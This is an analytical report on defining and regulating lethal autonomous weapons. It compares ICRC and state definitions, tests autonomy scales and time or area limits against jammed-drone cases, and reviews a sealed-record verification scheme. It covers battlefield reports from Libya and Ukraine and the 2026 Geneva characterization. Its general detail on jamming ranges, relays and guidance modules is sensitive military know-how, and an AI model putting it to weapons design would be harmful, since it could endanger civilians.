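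The Chair had also proposed that the people responsible for a weapon must be able, "where feasible", to interrupt or disable it. The United States and Britain argued that IHL contains no such duty and that the proposal held these weapons to a higher standard than others. The final text has only a general statement that control is needed to uphold compliance with the law, and it omits the word "human" before "control", which Austria regretted. The original proposal might have done little about case D, because a commander could say that interrupting a jammed drone was not feasible. It would have done more if states had judged feasibility when they designed the drone.

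The final report asks for limits on types of target, duration, geographical scope and scale only "where necessary", and it gives no figures. In *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* (2023), Article 36 called these provisions "weakly formulated scraps". It also ridiculed the main conclusion, that states must not use weapons incapable of complying with IHL, as circular.

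The six states' draft articles came closer to a usable definition. They describe weapons that can "identify, select, and engage targets with lethal force" after activation, without further operator input. The wording resembles the US directive's, with "identify" and "lethal" added. Because of the "and", a weapon must be able to perform all three functions, so the drone in case B falls outside the definition if its tracker cannot choose a new vehicle. It is unclear whether "lethal" covers the munition in case E, which attacks equipment, though a warhead that destroys a radar can also kill its crew.

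Under the draft articles, autonomy alone does not make a weapon unlawful. Commanders must intend to strike "specific or potential targets" that are military objectives, and the word "potential" allows the searches in cases D and E. The articles suggest self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanisms as ways to limit how long and how far a weapon operates. They include monitoring the weapon only as a precaution that may be feasible, and they have no rule about what the weapon must do when its link fails.

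| Definition | A, remote piloting | B, locked target | C, lost and regained target | D, link working | D, jammed | E, no link from launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC 2016 | No | No, as clarified in 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ICRC 2021 | No | No | Depends on which vehicle it hits | No | Yes | Yes |
| Taddeo and Blanchard 2022 | No | Arguably | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Six-state draft articles 2023 | No | No, if the tracker cannot switch | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if "lethal" fits |

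The functional definitions cover far more than the narrow national ones. By 2025 the functional wording had become common, and it had carried over into the drafts the CCW GGE on LAWS worked on from 2024. SIPRI (2025) also used a version of it, but reported that states still disagreed over definitions.

### Why levels of autonomy did not become a threshold

A numerical measure of autonomy would have been easier to apply than a definition whose verbs were in dispute. According to Taddeo and Blanchard's summary of the 2014 Geneva talks, some experts wanted objective criteria for measuring autonomy. Engineers already had scales that looked suitable.

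The best-known scale of automation has ten levels and dates from 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, and at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if a person approves. At level 6 it goes ahead unless the person objects within a limited time. At level 10 it decides and acts without regard to the person. A treaty could, in principle, ban weapons above a certain level.

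But one weapon can have several levels at once. After the operator in case B marks a vehicle, the drone steers itself at level 10, although the operator alone chose the target. An average of the two levels would describe neither the steering nor the choice of target. In 2000 Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens addressed this problem by proposing to rate four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A treaty that followed this approach would need to specify which function mattered. If it specified the choice of target, its definition would resemble the ICRC's.

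The level can also change during a flight. In case D the drone proposes a vehicle as a target and waits for approval, which is level 5. When the enemy jams the link, the drone chooses and attacks targets by itself, which is level 10. SAE International's scale for automated driving, which runs from 0 to 5, handles such changes by rating whichever driving feature is in use, so the same car can be at level 2 on a motorway and level 0 in a side street. This helps a driver, but a treaty that rated weapons this way would have the same weakness as any test based on use, because nobody could class the drone before launch.

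Jamming also has opposite effects at two neighbouring levels. At level 5 the weapon needs a human's approval, so if jamming blocks the signal, there is no attack. At level 6 the weapon attacks unless a human objects, and because jamming blocks any objection, it goes ahead as it would at level 10. A limit set at level 6 would therefore appear to require human supervision but would fail whenever the enemy switched on a jammer.

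In its 2018 conclusions, the GGE gave three reasons why a general threshold based on technical criteria alone "could pose difficulty". Autonomy is a spectrum, people's understanding of it changes with technology, and one weapon's functions can be autonomous to different degrees. The ICRC had likewise suggested in 2016 that states would learn more from studying the human role in targeting than from a purely technical "level of autonomy".

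### An illustration: 30 seconds without a link

A treaty could also set a limit on something simpler, such as time. A hypothetical rule could bar any weapon from attacking after more than 30 seconds without a link. A drone could enforce this with a clock that starts when the signal stops.

Under this rule, a drone flying at 25 metres per second in case B may strike a stationary vehicle if the drone loses its link within 750 metres of it. If the vehicle is driving away at 10 metres per second, that distance falls to 450 metres. So far the limit seems sensible, because it leaves the vehicle less time to reach a village.

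But the rule also allows the drone in case D to search for 20 seconds and attack what it finds. In that time it flies 500 metres. If its camera covers a strip 100 metres wide, it examines 5 hectares and may strike any vehicle of the right type there, including one that no person has seen. The rule forbids a cruise missile from flying to a building that a human chose if it flies without a link for an hour, because an hour is 120 times the limit.

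A shorter limit does not help, because any period long enough for a drone to reach a target chosen by a person also gives another drone time to search for one that nobody chose. At 10 seconds, the drone in case B has to keep its link until it is 250 metres from its target, and the drone in case D can still search for 10 seconds.

If every brief contact resets the clock that measures time without a signal, a drone that receives half a second of signal every 29 seconds can search indefinitely. If the clock instead adds up all the time without a signal, a drone that flies behind several hills may reach the time limit before it gets to the target.

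An area limit gives different results. Suppose a weapon may attack only inside one square kilometre that a person marked on a map before launch. The cruise missile now complies, because its building is inside the square. The drone in case B complies until the vehicle crosses the boundary. It must then break off, even though a human chose that vehicle. The drone in case D can search the whole square in 400 seconds, and the munition in case E can circle over it for hours. A square kilometre of desert may contain only one military lorry, while the same area of a town contains hundreds of vehicles, so the size of the area is a poor measure of the danger to civilians.

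A limit on the number of attacks is weaker still for one-way drones, which can strike only once. All five cases would comply with a limit of one attack per launch. An army could also send a hundred drones instead of one that attacks a hundred times. The limit would mainly restrict reusable weapons, such as an aircraft that fires four missiles at four buildings a human has chosen, or a ship's gun that defends against several missiles at once.

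| Illustrative rule | B, stationary vehicle at 750 m | D, 20-second search | E, search lasting hours | Cruise missile, one hour to a chosen building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 30 seconds without a link | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Only within one marked square kilometre | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| One attack per launch | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
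| For comparison: does the software choose the target? | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Combining the three rules would not distinguish case B from case D either, because both comply with all three. The cluster munitions convention could use numerical limits because it also required each submunition to detect and engage a single target. A rule on autonomous weapons would also need a functional test alongside its numerical limits.

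Numbers work better as limits on weapons that a functional definition already covers. A weapon that searches a smaller area for less time has fewer chances to hit the wrong thing, and a commander can learn more about that area beforehand. The ICRC treated duration, area and scale as limits of this kind in 2021, as did the six states in their draft articles. The right figures would vary with the terrain, the weapon and the number of civilians nearby, which is a fair reason for a general treaty to leave them out, but it means that each army sets its own.

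### Two drones with different software

A functional definition settles what to measure but makes cheating easier, because two drones that look identical may differ only in their software. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, warned that making a semi-autonomous weapon fully autonomous "could be as simple as throwing a (software) switch".

Gubrud (2014) pointed out in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that a communications link does not show that a vehicle can't operate by itself. If a vehicle has neither a cockpit nor a link, it is reasonable to infer that its makers intend it to operate by itself.

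A ban on all armed drones would be much easier to verify, because inspectors can see bomb bays and the fittings for weapons under a wing. But *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) says that about 40 countries have such aircraft and will not give them up soon. Altmann also doubts that armies would let foreign inspectors read their control software. Even if they did, an army could load a different version soon after the inspection. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence has called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable".

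Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking attacks instead of weapons. Their treaty would require a responsible person to select each target and order each attack, with narrow exceptions for some defensive weapons. After an attack, a state suspected of breaking this rule would have to produce a record of the order.

The record would include the video the operator saw, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and commander. The state would keep this material itself. A sealed device at the control station would calculate a "hash", a short code derived from the whole record, and store it with the time of the attack order. Changing a single bit of the record would produce a different hash, but nobody could reconstruct the record from the hash. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its hardware and software would be open for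 anyone to examine.

A second glass box on the weapon would record when it fired. Immediately after the attack, the control station would send its code over the link to the weapon's box. If the order came before the shot and the code reached the weapon, inspectors would have evidence that the station and the weapon were in contact. An international organisation would collect the codes during periodic inspections. Months later, when the military details no longer mattered, it could ask for the full record of a particular attack, recalculate the hash and compare it with the code it had collected.

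Altmann suggests selecting some attacks at random and others for suspicious signs, such as a reaction too fast for a human or a swarm that split into more groups than the available operators could have controlled. He expects the extra cost to be negligible because armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks.

The hash proves that nobody altered the record after sealing it, but not that the operator thought about the target. An operator who approves every suggestion within a second would still leave a valid record. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove even who gave a command.

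### Sealed records under jamming

The proposal needs a working link when jamming is most likely to have cut it. If the drone loses contact before the attack, the control station cannot send its code to the weapon afterwards. A one-way drone also destroys its own glass box on impact. A stronger box might survive, but it would usually land on the enemy's side of the front.

For weapons that destroy themselves in the attack, Altmann instead proposes that the weapon send its data to the control station beforehand and that the station calculate and store both codes. That works for case A. In case B, the record would show the operator marking the vehicle and would include the picture until the link failed, but it would contain nothing from the last 30 seconds.

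The record in case C could be identical to the one in case B, because the two cases differ only after the link fails. Investigators would need to compare the marked vehicle with the wreck, or find footage filmed by someone else. In case D there would be no attack order. That is suspicious if investigators can connect the drone to the strike, but its owner could say that it had crashed or belonged to someone else. An army could also tell its operators to mark a vehicle, no matter which, whenever they expected to lose the signal. Every later search would then begin with a valid record of a human choice.

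A treaty would have to specify whether a missing record counts as a breach. If it did, armies would have to give up the strike in case B along with the search in case D, and an enemy could create apparent breaches by jamming. If jamming excused a missing record, armies could use it as a cover for searches. Altmann's list of problems that still need research includes the rules for self-destructing weapons and the ways a state might cheat.

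## Jamming in combat and weapons that keep going, 2020 to 2026

Many of the drones now used in Ukraine can finish an attack after jamming has cut the link to their operator. As far as outsiders can tell, a person chooses the target for most of these drones before the link is lost. A few reports describe weapons that chose targets themselves, but nearly all of these reports rely on claims by a manufacturer or one side in a war.

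### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2020, forces of Libya's UN-recognised government drove back troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar near Tripoli. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya described the fighting to the Security Council a year later in its *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). In a two-sentence passage reprinted in the ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the Panel wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating soldiers. The Kargu-2 is a small loitering munition made by the Turkish company STM. The Panel added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

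The passage does not prove that a machine hunted people on its own, though many readers thought it did. The "or" means that ordinary remotely piloted aircraft might have carried out all the attacks, and "remotely engaged" suggests a pilot. A weapon that does not require a data connection may still have had one during the attack, and the passage does not mention jamming. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) pointed out that the Panel did not specify whether anyone was killed. A news report archived by the AI Incident Database adds that the drone attack takes up only a brief part of a 548-page document.

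The word "find" is the best evidence that the Panel meant a drone that searches for its own targets. A Kargu-2 that looked for vehicles by itself from launch would be much like the munition in case E. It would need no data connection, but neither would a drone that strikes a lorry its operator has already marked, as in case B.

According to The Independent, STM described the Kargu-2 as using machine learning to classify objects and to select and engage targets. But after the Panel's report came out, STM denied that the drone could strike autonomously, as Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reported. Companies have reason to emphasise a drone's software when selling it and to play it down when the UN is asking about a battle.

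In its *Response to report of killer robots in Libya*, Stop Killer Robots nevertheless read the passage as revealing that autonomous weapons had been used. The Panel's words show only that its experts believed a weapon able to attack without a link was in Libya and probably took part in the fighting.

### How often drones hit, with and without guidance

Far more evidence has come from Ukraine. The most detailed public study of its drones is CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025. Its author, Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, interviewed dozens of military officials and manufacturers, many of them about first-person-view (FPV) drones, which are small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera.

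Front-line operators told Bondar that FPV missions usually succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, or 30 to 50 percent with highly skilled pilots. Interviewees put the rate at 70 to 80 percent when software steers the drone through its final approach. Bondar concluded that this guidance makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed.

That ratio depends on the starting success rate. Reaching 70 or 80 percent multiplies the rate by 3.5 to 4 if it starts at 20 percent, by 7 to 8 if it starts at 10 percent, and by about 1.5 for a pilot who already hits half the time. Bondar also reports that units now need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This is consistent with the success rates, since an army uses about eight drones per hit at 12 percent and 1.3 at 75 percent.

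These figures are recollections, not a count of flights. People from several military organisations and companies agreed on them, but some of those companies sell the guidance. A hit also means landing within what operators call a "reasonable" radius, so a flight can count as a hit even if the drone misses the spot that would destroy a tank.

The failure rate also doesn't measure how many drones are lost to jamming. If 85 to 90 percent of ordinary FPV missions failed in early 2025, jamming caused at most that share to fail, and probably much less. Bondar lists pilot error, hills and buildings that block the signal, and the difficulty of hitting moving vehicles as other causes, but she doesn't say how many losses each cause accounts for. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who commanded Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, said that Ukraine's own jammers frequently interfered with its drones.

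The range of the jammers affects how long a drone has to fly unsupervised. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach about 200 to 300 metres, and use larger ones to cover wide areas. A drone flying at 25 metres per second crosses the last 300 metres in 12 seconds. According to CSIS, targeting software could lock on from an average of 1 kilometre in combat, up from 300 metres in earlier versions. If the only jammer is the one beside the target, an operator who marks a vehicle from 1 kilometre away still has 28 seconds to call off the attack before the link is jammed.

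### What the guidance does once the link has gone

The most widely used systems belong to case B. With the Ukrainian VGI-9, the pilot finds a target on the video feed, confirms it and switches on the lock, and the drone then steers itself to the selected point. If the link survives, the pilot can still make small corrections. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a module that works similarly and told CSIS that the module costs about $50 to $100. When the pilot flips a switch, a red square appears around the target vehicle and the software takes over the flying.

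Russia has comparable weapons. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* identifies the Lancet-3 loitering munition as the first Russian drone with machine vision, in the second half of 2023. The institute described machine vision as a way to deal with drones losing their operator's signal on the way to a target. In June 2025 it judged that such drones still needed people to tell targets apart.

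Case C arises whenever one of these trackers loses sight of its vehicle. The Fourth Law's module keeps redrawing the edges of the marked object as it moves, which helps the drone stay with the right vehicle but cannot help once a barn hides it. Some makers advertise a way to recover the target. Helsing, a German company that supplies Ukraine, says its HX-2 drone can search for, re-identify and engage targets without a continuous data connection. If "re-identify" means finding the same lorry, the operator has still chosen the target, but if it means finding another of the same model, the software has chosen it. The reported hit rates do not show how often a drone struck a vehicle other than the one its pilot marked, so they cannot settle which of these happens.

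A few products already had the features needed for case D in early 2025. ZIR System's kit, for example, detects targets automatically, and CSIS reports that it can find and attack targets within a set zone without communications. Its software recognises tanks and artillery, but also civilian cars and minivans. A tool that labels objects for a pilot needs the civilian categories to avoid mistaking a minivan for an armoured vehicle. But a drone searching alone could attack civilian vehicles unless somebody has specified which categories to attack.

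The Swift Beat Bumblebee, a small drone from former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company, shows how one product can span several cases. According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said in March 2026 that the drone's AI helps it pick out a particular target, lock on and strike. It can work with or without a pilot, including under jamming. If a pilot always marks the target before the link fails, the drone is case B. If it can also choose the target without a pilot, it is case D.

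### How many are in use

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Breaking Defense reported Bondar's caution that the true number might be much higher. She estimated that the armed forces wanted at least half of the drones they bought in 2025 to have AI guidance, which would have been about a million.

Later reports describe growing use but give no total. *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (Newser, January 2026), summarising the New York Times, said that drones on both sides sometimes completed the final seconds of an attack on their own. *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (24 Канал, August 2026) cited an analyst in one of Ukraine's drone regiments, who said that Ukraine increasingly used drones able to finish a mission after jamming had cut the link.

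Almost all of this guidance appears to steer a weapon towards a target that a pilot has picked. The Norwegian engineering magazine Teknisk Ukeblad reported in June 2026 that pilots still flew Ukraine's drones by hand to the target area, and neural networks steered them for the last part of the flight (Valle 2026, *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*). Meduza's *NYT* (2026) likewise states that armies had used machine vision at scale only to lock on to targets an operator had already chosen.

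Russia's long-range Geran drones now navigate by comparing the ground below with stored map images, so they depend less on satellite signals that Ukraine can jam, according to Murdoch (2026) in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*. When a Geran uses this method to reach a power station, a person has still chosen the target. The software would be selecting targets only if it also searched for something to hit on arrival.

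### Reports of drones that chose their own targets

In June 2026 the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that Ukraine had sent ten autonomous quadcopters to the front in 2024 with a "Terminator Mode" switched on. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Operators later inspected the area with piloted drones and found a couple of dead soldiers and a truck, which they took to be the results of the attack.

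If the account is right, the drones resembled the munition in case E, except that they hunted people and vehicles instead of radars. Somebody switched on the search before launch, so jamming did not trigger it. A second drone's footage of a wrecked truck can show that an attack succeeded, but not how the truck was chosen. The only public evidence for that is a statement by a man in the drone business, made two years later at an embassy press event. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar and treats the account as unconfirmed.

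The other Ukrainian report comes from a better-placed source, Mykhailo Fedorov, whom President Zelensky had recently dismissed as defence minister. Fedorov said in July 2026 that Ukraine had tested a drone that chooses targets with no radio connection to a pilot. The tests were strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea, and the drone was not in mass production (Kramer, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, 2026). However, Fedorov publicly championed robotic warfare and said he might join a company working on such a weapon.

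The best-documented Russian case is an attack on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, in which a Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station, hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian officers and drone experts told the New York Times that people had programmed the drone to fly to that station and choose its exact target there by itself, most likely a propane tank (Kramer 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*). Bondar called it the first documented case of civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone of this kind. Three days before the attack, *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko 2026) had described AI-enabled Molniya drones over the city.

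If every detail is correct, the answer to the ICRC's question, whether a person chose the specific target, depends on whether the target was the station or each tank. If it was the station, people chose it, and the software only selected which part to hit. If it was each tank, people chose a type of object and a place to look, and the software selected the individual object, as in case E. One way to decide would be to find out whether the drone would have attacked tanks in a neighbouring yard if the station had had none. If so, it was selecting targets in any ordinary sense.

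The drone failed to steer around a building and never reached whatever target it had selected, so the deaths do not show that the software selected the wrong target. A drone flying to preset coordinates could have hit the same building.

Russian use seems to have continued. On 2 December 2026 Russia attacked Kyiv with drones that have an autonomous guidance system, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. She adds that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, but this does not establish whether the drones used against Kyiv did so.

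Such reports have not settled whether autonomous weapons are in use in Ukraine, partly because people define the term differently. Bondar wrote in March 2025 that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield", reserving the word for systems that pursue goals in complex surroundings with little or no supervision. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* stated that autonomous weapons were now being deployed there. The evidence changed between the two statements, but anyone who counts case B as autonomous could have made the campaign's claim in 2023, when the Lancet-3 appeared.

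### What a wreck can show

Investigators in Zaporizhzhia examined drones that had cameras but no antennas for an operator's signal. The one that killed three people was flying with about five others, none of them transmitting. The wrecks contained Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which cost a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said the data on the computer from the fatal strike was not encrypted, so experts could read its stored images of the terrain and the code listing the objects the drone would attack.

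The missing antennas rule out a pilot controlling the drone by radio, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. The computer proves little by itself. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) notes that Nvidia confirmed the model from photographs and that Ukrainian intelligence had found the same one in a Russian cruise missile. The list of targets is much stronger evidence, because a drone that only had to reach set coordinates wouldn't need one.

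Outsiders still cannot verify much of this. Meduza observed that the wreck of the drone that killed the three civilians does not appear in the New York Times article, and the drones Ukrainian officials showed reporters were two others. Ukraine has an interest in publicising Russian attacks on civilians, which is a reason to treat the findings with care but not to assume they are false.

| Evidence | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
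|---|---|---|
| No antenna and no cable | Nobody controlled the drone during the attack | Case E, or a flight to fixed coordinates |
| An antenna | An operator had a link at some point | Any of cases A to D |
| A camera and a powerful computer | The drone processed images on board | Navigation by images, or any of cases B to E |
| Code listing types of target | The software could recognise those objects | Whether it chose among them or pointed them out to a pilot |
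| Video of an operator marking a vehicle | A person chose a target | Whether the drone hit that vehicle (B) or another (C) |

A witness on the ground has even less evidence, because a drone diving on a car looks the same whether a pilot is steering it, a tracker is following the car, or the software selected the car a moment ago. If the link failed in flight, even the pilot may not know how the attack ended.

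The code in Zaporizhzhia was readable only because nobody had encrypted it. CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies encrypt their targeting software so that Russia cannot copy it. Russia can do the same, and investigators would then have only the hardware to examine. The sealed records that Gubrud and Altmann proposed would help, but only if the army that launched the drone cooperates.

### Keeping the link

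Besides letting the drone finish alone, armies have other responses to jamming. The most successful is a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone and carries video and commands as light, leaving no radio signal to jam. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that fibre-optic drones made up 70 percent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard in September 2026, up from about a fifth. The National Guard is only one branch of Ukraine's forces, but its experience shows that a unit under heavy jamming can keep pilots in control of most of its drones.

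The drone has to carry the whole spool of cable, so a longer reach means more weight and less room for explosives. It can fly no further than the cable allows. The cable can also snag on trees or break, and, as with a jammed radio, somebody must have decided beforehand what the drone does next.

A relay, usually another drone, repeats the operator's signal from closer to the target. If a 10-watt jammer is 2 kilometres from the drone and the operator is transmitting at 1 watt from 20 kilometres away, the jammer's signal is 1,000 times stronger when it reaches the drone. With a 1-watt relay 2 kilometres from the drone, the jammer's signal is only ten times stronger, which a good radio has some chance of overcoming. But the army has to keep a second aircraft close to the enemy for the whole attack. CSIS found that relays are not always available or reliable on a fast-changing battlefield, and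 that they only partly solve the problem of hills and buildings blocking the signal.

Radios can also resist jamming by changing frequency and transmitting with more power. The American company Shield AI told CSIS that its V-BAT reconnaissance aircraft passed a 2024 test in Ukraine against seven powerful jammers at once. In a second demonstration, the company said, the aircraft flew 95 kilometres into contested territory, found a Russian air-defence battery and sent back coordinates for a rocket strike. Shield AI credits the aircraft's navigation software as well as its radio. Its factory could build 120 of the aircraft a year, which is enough for reconnaissance but too few for an army that uses up small drones by the hundred thousand.

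### Does jamming make autonomy unavoidable?

Many people in the drone business argue that jamming pushes armies toward autonomous weapons. They say jamming is strongest near the target, so a drone that depends on its pilot tends to fail on its final approach. An army whose drones can carry on alone will hit more targets for the same money, and its enemy will have to copy it or lose. The title of LB.ua's interview with The Fourth Law's communications director translates as "It is no longer possible to stop the development". *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published by the Ukrainian government platform UNITED24 Media, sets the ethical objections against a country's need to survive.

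The argument is persuasive for drones that finish an attack but much weaker for drones that choose what to attack. The jump from 10 or 20 percent to 70 or 80 came from software that takes over after the operator has confirmed the target, which is how CSIS defines last-mile guidance. Those figures show the value of case B, and nobody has published comparable ones for case D.

The two sides disagree about where the link fails. If the jammer reaches 300 metres and the tracker locks on at a kilometre, the pilot can choose the target before losing the link, and the software only has to complete the dive. If jamming begins 10 kilometres out, the drone flies for 400 seconds before it arrives, and a vehicle that was on the road at the start may be far away by the end. A person can still choose a fixed target, such as a bridge, from a map, and the drone can navigate to it using stored images. Jamming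 only pushes an army towards letting software choose the target if the target is moving, the jamming covers a wide area, and neither a cable nor a relay can reach.

That situation does occur in war, and an army that refuses to let drones search will lose some opportunities. But the situation is much narrower than the general claim that drones need autonomy because of jamming. According to CSIS, Ukraine's Lyutyi drone flew much of its route by itself but was mainly under manual control in its final approach. The drone reportedly carried out up to 80 percent of the successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. Ukrainian officials would not explain how operators stayed in contact with it when targets could be more than 1,250 kilometres away.

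Armies also want independent drones for reasons that would mostly remain even if radio links could not be jammed. Ukraine's main aim is to take soldiers out of direct combat, because Russia has more of them. Drone pilots have become prime targets, and guidance software cuts the training they need to as little as half an hour. A drone that sends no radio signals is also harder to detect. An attacker could have programmed the coordinates of the petrol stations in Zaporizhzhia, since they do not move, but a drone that recognises a tank can be more accurate.

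Some of the reluctance comes from the military too. Valle reported that full autonomy might be technically possible but was hardly desirable for armed forces. The BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* found that Ukrainian developers are cautious about defences that rely entirely on AI. One reason, according to Bondar, is that officers cannot easily predict what a trained network will do in combat. Commanders with troops near the search area have as much reason to worry about this as civilians do.

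### What officials say about approval

Ukrainian officials usually say that a person approves an attack before its last stage. While he was minister, Fedorov said that new interceptor drones automated up to 95 percent of the work of shooting down a Shahed. A person watches the incoming drones, selects one and authorises the attack, and the interceptor does the rest, according to the Odessa Journal. If jamming cuts the link after the person authorises the attack, it is case B, against an uncrewed target. The deputy defence minister, Yuriy Myronenko, told the BBC that a fully computer-guided system did not yet exist, although Ukraine had "partly implemented it in some devices".

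In 2025, officers and manufacturers told Bondar that people still made the decisions to attack and that operators could override the software. For a jammed drone, that holds only until the link fails. By Fedorov's account, the drones in the Crimean tests were an exception to what Bondar was told, because they had no radio link through which anyone could have approved a target.

Russia has been vaguer, arguing in its papers for the Geneva talks that each state should decide for itself how people control these weapons, and that direct control is only one way of doing it. A commander could meet that standard by limiting a drone's targets and flight time before launch. NATO's 2021 AI strategy calls for armed forces to be able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. It does not specify how they should do this when the enemy has jammed the signal, or whether a drone that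 searches as programmed counts as behaving in an unintended way.

Ukraine had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon when Bondar wrote. A Ukrainian officer who switched a drone to search for its own targets would still have had to obey international humanitarian law, but no Ukrainian rule on autonomy covered whether the drone's link to its operator had to be working.

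## How the Geneva characterization was drafted, 2024 to September 2026

While armies in Ukraine adapted their drones to jamming, diplomats in Geneva tried to agree on which weapons their talks covered. The Group of Governmental Experts worked from a "rolling text", a draft set of elements for a possible agreement. Its Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced the draft in 2024 and kept revising it. He later told the preparatory committee for the Review Conference that the Group had spent 30 days of formal meetings on the task over three years, according to a software-generated United Nations transcript, which may contain small errors.

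The Group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, with the definition in paragraph 25. Aurel Sari quotes it in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). It covers one or more weapons working with other technology, if together they are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", can kill in doing so, and can act without the operator stepping in. Subparagraph 25A deals with targets that people choose in advance, 25B with uses that kill nobody, and 25C with future changes to the wording.

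The Group calls the paragraph a characterization. Pakistan explained that the characterization does not prohibit or permit anything by itself, because the prohibitions and regulations are in other paragraphs. But those paragraphs apply only to weapons that fit the characterization, so governments had good reason to argue over its wording. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists five drafts and sets of suggestions from 2026 alone. Almost every phrase in the main sentence changed in the last nine months.

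| Version | Components | What the system does | Lethality | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | "functionally integrated combination" | "can identify, select, and engage" | Only in the name and subparagraph B | No intervention by "a human operator in the execution of these tasks" |
| 5 June 2026 | "functionally integrated technological components" | "can identify, select and engage" | Only in the name and subparagraph B | No intervention by "a human operating the system" |
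| 31 August 2026 | Components "that operate together" | "to identify, select and engage" | "with lethal force" | No intervention by "a human being operating the system" |
| Adopted 4 September 2026 | Components "operating together" | "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging" | "in a way that results in loss of life" | No intervention by "a human being operating the system" |

### Three verbs joined by "and"

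Norway told the Group on 31 August that identification had once been an alternative characteristic but was now part of a cumulative list, according to the United Nations transcript of that morning. Norway called accepting this change a big concession. A drone might recognise tanks and fly the attack by itself, but always wait for a person to approve each target and abandon the attack if jamming blocks the reply. Such a drone identifies and engages targets but never selects them. A definition that treated identifying and selecting as alternatives would cover it, but one that requires all three functions does not.

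South Africa wanted the text to require that a system "positively identify" its target, to add certainty and help with accountability. Norway agreed with the sentiment but pointed out that the wording would limit the characterization to weapons that identify targets well and exclude those that do it badly, which are more worrying.

Sari's Lieber Institute article, *Target Selection by Machines*, puts the boundary at the step where a weapon picks out the particular object. Of the three verbs, "select" describes that step best, and each extra verb gives a manufacturer another way to argue that a weapon falls outside the definition. The maker of a munition like the Harpy could say that its users had identified the targets before launch. But subparagraph 25A states that a system is not excluded from the characterization merely because a person sets the characteristics of its targets, so the extra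 verbs probably do little harm.

### Components that operate together

The Chair's November 2024 draft described an "integrated combination" of weapons and components, and later drafts added "functionally". Sari explains that functional integration limited the system to parts the weapon needs to work. A missile battery may receive data from a military weather station, but it can fire without it, so the station is not part of the weapon.

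Russia wanted the characterization to cover systems whose sensors, command equipment and weapons are separate units. Israel feared that "functionally" would extend it to outside sources of information, and the United States said the term did not work for its delegation. On the afternoon of 31 August, the Chair replaced "functionally" with "that operate together", which he said was simpler and "ultimately conveys the same meaning" (United Nations, 2026, transcript).

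Sari doubts that the meaning is the same. Engineers design a launcher to fire a particular missile, but sensors, computers and weapons in a military network can work together much more loosely. One sensor may find a target, another may confirm it, and the closest weapon may strike. The combination that counts as an autonomous weapon can therefore change from one attack to the next. The test is capability, so a sensor might count as part of a weapon merely because it could contribute to an attack. Governments might then have to give the sensor the legal review that Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons. Sari finds it unclear whether the Group intended this.

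The effect of jamming on such a network depends on when it happens. Suppose a scout drone films a road, a computer at a command post picks out a lorry, and an attack drone without recognition software flies to the lorry's coordinates. Together they can identify, select and engage a target. If jamming isolates the attack drone before it receives the coordinates, it cannot select a target, and the three no longer operate together. If jamming isolates it afterwards, it still strikes a target that software chose, although the drone alone would not fit the characterization.

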